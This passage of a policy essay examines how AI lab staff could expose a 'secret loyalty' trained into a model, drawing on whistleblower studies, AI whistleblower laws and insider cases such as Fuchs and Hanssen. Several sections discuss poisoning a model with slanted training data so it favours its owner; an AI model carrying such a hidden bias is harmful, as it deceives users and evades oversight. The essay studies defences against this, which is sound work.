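These statistics explain little about why people speak up. Beri and Baker (2026) studied individual whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent about two hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 items of information.

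At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, though most had others as well. At least a third had a grudge, and 27% stood to gain financially. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information), and four people received death threats. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblowers had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their reports.

The sample leaves out everyone who kept quiet and everyone whose report failed, so the 87% doesn't mean that most people with moral objections speak up. Famous cases are also unusual, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Only 13% of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, but that may be because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous.

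At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Compartmentation in a hidden AI project would keep that knowledge from a lab's staff. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit, so complicity doesn't stop everyone from reporting, and some people may report partly to clear their names.

In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of about three years, and in a quarter of them it lasted eight years or more. Yet at least two-thirds of all 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Much of the time probably passed before they found out, or after they had reported it without result. The early reports also suggest that p is highest soon after someone learns the secret, so a chief whose team has kept quiet for two years may be safer than the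 formula implies.

Staff who are certain to expose a project eventually could still do so far too late, because three years is a very long time in AI. In October 2023, three years before Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings, Google hadn't yet released the first Gemini. A secret loyalty that survived for three years could get into several generations of a lab's models, and the lab's chief might need it for only one election. Even the 12 months that a typical fraud lasts is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's proposal.

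### Biopreparat and Theranos

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure channels for reporting secret AI projects, along with the kinds of intelligence work governments have used to look for covert weapons programmes. Such intelligence work can fail badly, as it did with the largest of those programmes.

Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a front of civilian research. The Soviet leadership set it up in 1973 and 1974, soon after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), it probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. The Federation of American Scientists gives a lower figure of 25,000 to 32,000 for the whole Soviet programme.

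Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director, followed in 1992. Even then, Western governments learned only about the nominally civilian part of the program. Zilinskas describes the part run by the Ministry of Defence as larger and more important, and the defectors could reveal little about it.

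Suppose only 10,000 people at Biopreparat understood what they were working on. If each had a 1% chance of exposing it each year, there should have been about 100 reports a year. The real chance was evidently thousands of times smaller, or else most reports never reached anyone who took them seriously.

No AI company could match the conditions that kept Biopreparat secret. Biopreparat's staff lived in a police state, couldn't freely travel abroad, and had no independent newspaper to call. Their leaders could also offer them a justification, since according to Davis, the Soviet Union didn't believe that the United States had really given up its own biological weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless. An engineer at an AI company who didn't believe its leaders' similar story about a rival lab could resign and talk to a journalist the same afternoon.

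Theranos is a more encouraging case, and much closer to an AI lab. The Californian start-up claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, who had joined soon after university, saw its machines fail quality checks. Shultz complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and then to his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board, but he persuaded neither of them.

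Cheung and Shultz left in 2014. They and a former director of the company's laboratory became sources for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015, about two years after Theranos had begun testing customers in pharmacies. Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors found serious faults, and in 2016 it revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

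Two junior employees helped to bring down a company despite its lawyers and famous directors, but they had an advantage that a lab's junior engineers might lack. A quality check uses a sample for which the right answer is already known, so anyone present can see when the machine gets it wrong. There is no known right answer for how favourable a summary of a bill should be, so an engineer could use the chief's model every day without ever seeing it fail.

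### After somebody reports

Grimes assumed that one leak is enough to end a secret, but Hagen thinks this is false even for Grimes's own examples. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. Another group, which included a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. At least three people had revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did, and one of them had alerted Congress, but Snowden brought documents that proved it.

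For a report to matter, it has to reach somebody who understands it, believes it and has the power to act.

Technical evidence of wrongdoing can be hard to recognise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that whistleblowers need enough information to recognise a violation, and so do the people they tell. Suppose one of the chief's engineers takes the training data to a member of the lab's board. The board member would see thousands of dull documents about suppliers and legislation, none of which looks sinister by itself. To detect the slant they give a model, someone would have to train one model with the documents and another without them, then compare the two.

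The director also has to believe the engineer rather than the chief, who will say that the documents correct an unfair bias. People often prefer the reassuring explanation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, and that November a Russian magazine reported that an explosion there had released deadly bacteria. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted 13 years later that the facility was the source. Davis mentions that a senior British official described the threat from biological weapons as "nebulous" in 1979.

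Many reports go to people who can't do much about them. In the ACFE's cases, whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who might be involved in a hidden project. A regulator has more power but may be too busy to notice a report. According to Beri and Baker, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and has only 30 to 50 people to sort through them, or at least 500 tips a year for each person. An unusual tip about how an AI model rates suppliers might get little attention.

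The formula can include these obstacles. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a recipient has a 70% chance of understanding a report, a 70% chance of believing it if they understand it, and a 70% chance of being able to stop the project if they believe it. Only about a third of reports would then succeed, which has the same effect as cutting p from 1% to 0.34%. The chance that a hundred people who know about a project get it stopped within a year falls from 63% to 29%. For the chief's four engineers, it falls from 4% to little more than 1%.

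## What protects AI lab staff who report, and to whom can they go?

Whether an engineer reports a hidden project depends partly on what they stand to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

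The news site Vox made the terms public on 17 May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had promised not to take back anyone's vested equity and had released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Many people must have seen these agreements before anyone exposed them, so money and a confidentiality clause can keep quite a large group quiet.

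In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate staff who go public after everything else has failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did little for them because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal.

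In July, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report to the agency, and a contract can break the rule even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. OpenAI replied that its policy preserved the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

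### California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It forbids labs from punishing covered employees for certain reports, or from using a contract or policy to prevent those reports, so OpenAI's old exit agreement couldn't lawfully block such a report today.

But SB 53 protects few people and covers few dangers. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and all contractors. Their report must concern either a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping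 with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The lab's directors and officers see the reports every quarter, but a report that accuses one of them is not shown to that person, so the chief in the secret-loyalty example would not see the engineer's report.

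An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

California's general labour law protects many more people than SB 53. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager, and may refuse to take part in one. This older law is often more useful to an engineer outside the safety teams, if the conduct that worries them is illegal.

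### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Lawyers and trackers disagree about whether it protects whistleblowers. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections among its provisions, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York all include them. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed them before the bill passed. MultiState is probably right, because Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a detailed comparison of the laws, lists such protections only for California and Illinois.

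New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. The employee doesn't have to predict 50 casualties to be protected. Engineers there may therefore have little need for separate protections for AI staff. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states.

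Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law bars developers from using rules or contracts to stop covered employees from disclosing breaches of the act, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting process (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

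### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member countries to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and the staff of suppliers. They are protected even if their report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. They can report within the company or go straight to an authority, which normally has three months to give them feedback. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

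The Directive also protects people who go to the press if an official report brought no appropriate action in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that someone would destroy the evidence.

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general AI models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, but would have to rely on American law if the lab found out and fired them. Most frontier lab staff work in the United States or in London, so the EU's stronger protection covers only a small share of them.

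### The federal bills

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry. It would cover reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI, or of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

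Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue the employer in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the claimant into private arbitration first.

Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

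Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would protect whistleblowers. Its procedures and remedies match the Senate bill's almost word for word, but it defines a violation only as a breach of federal law. It also adds, by cross-reference, disclosures that an existing statute protects when government employees make them, including reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Lab staff might therefore get the same protection, but a court would have to decide how a rule written for civil servants applies to a private company. Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the section mentions reports of violations of federal AI laws but not reports of dangers.

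### Has federal law replaced the state rules?

No federal statute has overridden these state protections so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House later issued an executive order that aimed to limit such laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes.

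Congress could still block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the June draft bill would do so for three years. A document from one sponsor's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize", according to Roll Call (2026). The draft would not block generally applicable state laws, so the ordinary labour laws of California and New York should remain in force.

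In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The sponsors' announcement doesn't mention whistleblowers. An online commentary, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, calls the whistleblower section the best-thought-out part of the June draft and criticises the new bill on whistleblowing. The commentary also reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill would override.

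SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive the new federal bill, which targets only transparency, audits and incident reports. But protection for reporting a breach of California's transparency rules would do little for staff once those rules were gone. The federal bill was still in committee in early September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

### An engineer finds something odd

Suppose an engineer who maintains a lab's training data finds thousands of new documents praising the chief's other businesses, and a request that the testing team drop its questions about suppliers. Nobody will explain either. The engineer correctly suspects that someone is training the model to favour the chief.

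In California, SB 53 probably won't protect the engineer. The engineer isn't responsible for handling catastrophic risks, and a model that slightly overrates some suppliers won't cause harm on the scale the law covers, such as 50 deaths. A member of the safety team might have a better argument if the lab had also made false public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids those. The engineer has to rely on the general labour law, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the plan is illegal. Selling a model as impartial while secretly training it to favour its owner could well be fraud or false advertising, but the engineer needs to work that out before reporting, probably with a lawyer.

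An engineer in the lab's Paris office would be in a better position. Misleading consumers breaches EU law that the Directive has covered from the start, and hiding the model's purpose from the AI Office might also breach the AI Act. The engineer could send the evidence to the AI Office without telling anyone at the lab.

If the Senate bill were law, the engineer would need to reasonably believe, to be protected, that the plan broke federal law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, or that the lab was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger. The bill lists only dangers to public safety, public health and national security, so it might not cover a model that slants summaries of legislation, even though such a model may be a danger to democracy. The bill also protects reports of "AI security vulnerabilities", but defines these as lapses that could let someone steal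 or otherwise acquire advanced AI, so a backdoor planted by the lab's own staff wouldn't obviously count.

| Whom the engineer tells | California now | EU now | Senate bill, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager with power to investigate | Protected if the plan seems illegal | Protected if the plan seems to breach EU rules | Protected if the plan seems to break federal law or to pose a listed danger |
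| A regulator | Same | Same, including the AI Office | Same |
| A friend at another lab | Not protected | Not protected in most cases | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected in most cases | Protected if official reports failed or the danger is imminent, among other conditions | Not protected |

California's frontier AI law is of little use against a secret loyalty, although this is among the most serious forms of misuse that a lab's leaders could attempt. Legislators wrote it with weapons and runaway models in mind. Older laws on fraud and deception do more to protect this engineer, because the chief is deceiving customers. Even that protection might disappear if the chief disclosed the bias in the small print.

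### Gaps in the protection

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want the Senate bill to pass, but they also give the most detailed criticism of it. They wrote their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps frontier lab staff raise concerns, and another research group. They think the bill already meets most of what a strong law needs, but they object to its phrase about a failure to "appropriately respond", because an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the lab's response was inadequate. The lab could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. In the engineer's case, the chief might announce an internal review of the data and put a friend in charge of it.

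The bill also wouldn't clearly protect outside evaluators against the labs whose models they test. Labs often let independent organisations test a model before release. A tester might see that the lab had left out bad results, but would be employed by the testing organisation, which the lab often doesn't pay. More people will be in this position, because Illinois will soon require large developers to have outside audits and several companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

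A similar gap left many whistleblowers in finance unprotected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protected public-company employees who reported fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to close this gap.

The Senate bill also doesn't protect staff who refuse to take part in misuse but don't report it. If the chief's four engineers declined to produce the slanted data and reported nothing, the chief could dismiss them without violating the bill. This is a strange omission for anyone who hopes staff will limit misuse by refusing to help. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for people who refuse orders they reasonably believe to be illegal, as California already does.

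More than half of famous whistleblowers suffer some retaliation, and a frontier lab can retaliate in unusual ways. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. The bill's double back pay might not cover shares that an employee hadn't yet earned, because American courts disagree about how to treat them. An engineer on a work visa who loses the job could also lose the right to stay in the country. The bill doesn't address that risk, and winning in court two years later is of limited use to someone who has already had to move abroad.

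Confidentiality agreements can deter staff from reporting even when no court would enforce them. The Senate bill would stop a lab from enforcing such an agreement against an employee who had made a protected disclosure, but it wouldn't punish the lab for asking staff to sign one. Most of OpenAI's former employees never tested their exit agreements. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and ban agreements that discourage reporting.

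### Trade secrets and classified work

Almost everything an employee could offer as evidence belongs to the lab. Since 2016, American law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that break no law. An employee who is worried about something legal may therefore have to describe it without showing evidence, which makes a technical claim much harder to believe.

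Reporting is harder still for staff who do classified work. An engineer on one of the Pentagon contracts can't lawfully show classified material to a journalist, or to a lawyer or director without the right clearance. Inspectors general and some congressional committees can receive it, and a 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. In July, the House took up a bill to strengthen that protection when a federal employee orders retaliation (U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026)). Even AIWI's proposal to protect some public disclosures leaves out classified information.

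The definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53, the June draft and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also exclude risks from lawful federal activity. The staff who resigned from Google over its Pentagon contract were mostly worried about uses that the government considers lawful, so these laws would have given them little reason to stay and report.

### The case against protecting everyone

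Labs have good reasons to want some limits. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit on portable storage and are worth billions of dollars. Employees who believe they can safely take documents may take far more than they need, and the recipients may not protect the files well. A foreign intelligence service could pose as a journalist or a support group and invite worried engineers to send evidence. A lab that fears leaks may also compartmentalise more, which would leave fewer employees able to notice misuse.

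A broad law could also protect nearly all lab staff at all times. Anthropic's head of alignment science thinks AI might kill everyone, so any colleague could plausibly claim to be reporting a danger to public safety. The law has to rely on the word "specific" to exclude such claims. Federal courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, which is a good reason to reuse it, but their cases concerned government employees and more familiar hazards.

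Unfounded reports cause problems too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that staff across all the labs come across 1,000 suspicious but innocent things in a year and report 2% of them, along with one real secret loyalty. The regulator then receives 21 reports, 20 of them mistaken. Investigating each one properly might mean training models with and without the disputed data. A regulator without technical staff can't do this, and may believe the lab's explanation every time. The Department of Labor can judge whether a lab punished an employee, but it is not equipped to judge whether the employee was right about the model. Europe's AI Office has technical specialists and legal powers to evaluate models, so it is a more promising recipient, at least for reports of AI Act breaches.

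Some employees may also report a concern mainly to make themselves harder to dismiss, and outsiders can find it very difficult to tell when this is happening. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. AIWI proposes that the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. California already has a similar rule. The presumption would help honest whistleblowers who can't prove a manager's motives, but it would sometimes make a lab keep a bad employee for longer.

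Most of these objections are much stronger against public disclosure than against confidential reports to an official. A law can protect an engineer who sends ten relevant files to a regulator without protecting one who posts the model's weights online. The EU also requires its members to penalise people who knowingly make false reports or public disclosures. The hardest cases arise when the regulator has done nothing. Gitau and colleagues would then let employees go public, which they argue could spare companies some heavier regulation. A lab might reply that regulators often don't act because nothing is wrong.

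### Company channels and outside help

Most engineers would try somebody inside the lab first. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to go to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to let staff report breaches of that policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. AIWI is campaigning for all the labs to publish their policies on raising concerns. Publication lets engineers read the policy without drawing attention to themselves by asking the legal department for a copy.

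The people who run an internal reporting channel work for the lab. That may not matter when a report is about a careless manager, but an engineer who reports the chief executive has to trust the compliance officer to take the report to the board without telling the chief executive first. California's rule about accused officers helps only if the lab follows it.

Outside help may therefore matter as much as the next statute. AIWI puts insiders in touch with specialist lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants towards legal defence costs. Its Third Opinion service is for people who aren't sure whether they have found anything. The engineer could ask, anonymously and without revealing confidential information, whether a few thousand flattering documents could change how a model compares suppliers. Independent experts, chosen jointly by the engineer and AIWI, would answer through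 a secure platform. If they said the documents easily could, the engineer would know much better what to look for next and what to tell a lawyer.

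## How have trusted insiders done harm without being stopped?

Whistleblower laws do little to stop a lone insider, because colleagues usually don't know there is anything to report. A more common reassurance is that people able to do great harm seldom want to. Skill takes years to acquire, and in that time most people also gain a career, colleagues and a reputation they would hate to lose.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described some practical obstacles to mass destruction: nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy feared that individuals would need only knowledge to misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had killed three people with bombs and badly injured a friend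 of Joy's. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the ability to kill huge numbers of people and the motive to do it may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and few such people want to kill strangers on that scale. Amodei worries that AI will break this correlation by guiding a disturbed loner through work that used to require an expert.

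Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that skilled people rarely want to carry out attacks. Amodei replies that if an attack requires a lot of ability, the people who succeed will have a lot of ability, however rare the motive is among experts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10,000 experts could carry out an attack and one of them wants to. Another ten million people lack the skill, and one in 1,000 of them wants to. That one expert would commit every attack, even though experts are ten times less likely to want to. If AI gave the skill to 1% of the others, there would be 100 new potential attackers.

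This argument is most convincing for mass murder that brings the murderer no benefit. Someone who gives a model a secret loyalty might expect to get rich, or might believe that the right side will benefit. They also have much less to lose if they expect never to be caught.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He joined Britain's atomic bomb research in 1941 and was soon passing what he learned to the Soviet Union. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked in the theoretical division and so understood the design of the plutonium bomb as a whole. He gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of that design. Many historians think espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

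Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union out of conviction. He later told British investigators he had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight each other to the death. Joseph Rotblat, who was also at Los Alamos in the autumn of 1944, acted on conscience too, but he resigned and kept the project's secrets. Fuchs had far more effect on the history of nuclear weapons than Rotblat did.

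Relying on staff to limit misuse means relying on employees to put their principles above their employer's wishes, without being able to choose those principles. An engineer who thinks that no single country should control powerful AI might copy a lab's best model for a foreign government, and feel just as principled as a colleague who reports the lab to a regulator. People also disagree about which betrayals to condemn. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, an insider at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station, set off explosives on the reactor before it began operating. He was working with the African National Congress against apartheid, and many people would now sympathise with his cause.

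Fuchs's colleagues saw him as quiet and hard-working, and he sometimes looked after their children. The British security service had reports that he was a communist, but it reviewed his case several times and judged the risk acceptable, partly because the project needed physicists. The Americans relied on the British clearance. No colleague exposed him. In 1949 codebreakers found evidence against him in wartime Soviet messages, and he confessed the following January, five months after the Soviet test. He served nine years in prison and then moved to East Germany.

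### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow from 1979 until 2001, with long breaks. For most of that time, his job was to counter Soviet and Russian spying. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), he gave away American strategies for nuclear war and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. In return he got more than $570,000 in cash and three diamonds.

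Because the FBI trusted him, he had access to far more than his work required. When he was new to New York, he spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in an unmonitored room. For his last six years, he worked unsupervised in a State Department liaison job that took up a few hours a day, and he had a computer that could open thousands of secret FBI documents.

Hanssen seemed an unlikely traitor. He had six children, went to mass every day and held strongly anti-communist views. But his colleagues saw plenty of things that should have cost him his access:

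- He revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing. His colleagues quietly tried to keep secrets from him afterwards, and a supervisor heard about it, but nobody put it in writing.
- He broke into the computers of colleagues and supervisors, got nervous, and told his managers that he had been exposing a security flaw. They believed him.
- Computer specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and suffered no consequences.

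His family knew more. In 1981 his wife caught him reading a message from Soviet military intelligence, but he played down what he had done. He said he also confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity. In August 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that she had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck took this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General believes Wauck said enough to justify a follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the concerns, partly because the FBI had no procedure for passing them on.

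In June 1997 the FBI received another warning, when Earl Pitts, a former agent who had pleaded guilty to spying for Moscow, said he suspected Hanssen. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Admits It Dismissed 1997 Tip About Hanssen* reports that officials looked into the tip briefly and then dropped it. The bureau was searching hard for a Russian spy at the time but was convinced that the spy worked for the CIA. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer and did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000.

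Hanssen followed that investigation on the FBI's computer system, where he also searched for his name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The system could record such searches, but nobody checked the records unless there was already an allegation.

Fear of detection may have restrained Hanssen when conscience, religion and a good career had not. He later told investigators that if he had thought he was very likely to be detected, "I would never have done it". He was a liar explaining his own conduct, but his behaviour gives this some support. He broke off contact in December 1991, just after the Soviet Union's collapse and the start of a new hunt for spies had made his position more dangerous. He claimed he had stopped out of guilt, but the inspector general doubts this.

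Information from a Russian source finally identified him in late 2000. The FBI lured him back to headquarters with a senior job so it could watch him, then arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. He got a life sentence. The inspector general recommended a permanent unit to look for spies inside the bureau, but the FBI took several years to agree, according to CBS News' *FBI's Internal Security Lacking*.

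### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and at least 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, sent the spores and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so the evidence never went before a jury.

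If Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, his career was part of the motive. He had spent years on an anthrax vaccine, and the Justice Department thinks this work seemed destined to fail without some unexpected event. The nuclear security researchers Bunn and Sagan suggest in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that he mainly wanted to revive interest in anthrax and might not have meant to kill anyone, since he could have killed many more people. A court-authorised panel of psychiatrists and other experts thought he also wanted revenge on imagined enemies. On either account, a scientist with decades of training had a reason to attack that an unskilled loner would not have had.

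The warning signs were mostly medical. Ivins sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, two years before he joined the laboratory. Lawfare quotes the panel's finding that his history should have disqualified him from "getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens". The information was in his medical record, but nobody pursued it. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that when the attacks happened, a psychiatrist who hadn't seen him for two decades immediately wondered whether he was responsible. Investigators were suspicious of him by 2004 but didn't question any of the people who had treated him until July 2008.

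The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, and CBS News reports that it didn't require regular reinvestigations until 2009. He didn't lose access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks until November 2007, after the FBI raided his house. He could still enter other laboratories until the following March, when the Army suspended him for failing to report an accident promptly. So the government's main suspect worked in a biodefence laboratory for more than six years after the attacks.

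There are serious doubts about the case against Ivins. Government scientists traced the spores to a flask called RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed this work and concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. According to a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, the flask was not the immediate source of the powder. Someone would have had to grow more spores from a sample, and the material sent to New York differed physically from that sent to Washington. Ivins knew how to grow spores, but so did others. The Justice Department says it ruled out everyone else with access to the flask, but ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes security before the attacks as spotty, which makes it harder to be sure who had access.

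The psychiatric evidence doesn't settle whether Ivins was the attacker either. An article in The Hospitalist criticises the panel for an appearance of bias, and points out that most of its behavioural experts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists. Many people with disturbing medical records never attack anyone. The FBI had also wrongly suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, publicly linking him to the case for years before deciding that he had never had access to the flask. If it was wrong about Ivins too, the real attacker may well have been another trusted scientist, whom nobody has caught.

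### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 the steam turbine at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp, Belgium, lost its lubricating oil and shut down. Somebody had opened a valve meant for emptying the oil quickly in a fire, and about 65,000 litres had drained away. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so no radiation escaped, but the damage cost more than €100 million and the reactor stayed off until December.

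Investigators concluded that this was sabotage, probably by someone who worked there. Many employees and contractors had permission to enter that part of the plant, so a colleague who saw one of them near the turbine would have had no reason to be suspicious. No witness came forward who could identify the culprit, and Belgian prosecutors never brought anyone to trial. The operator later added cameras and stopped letting people enter sensitive areas alone.

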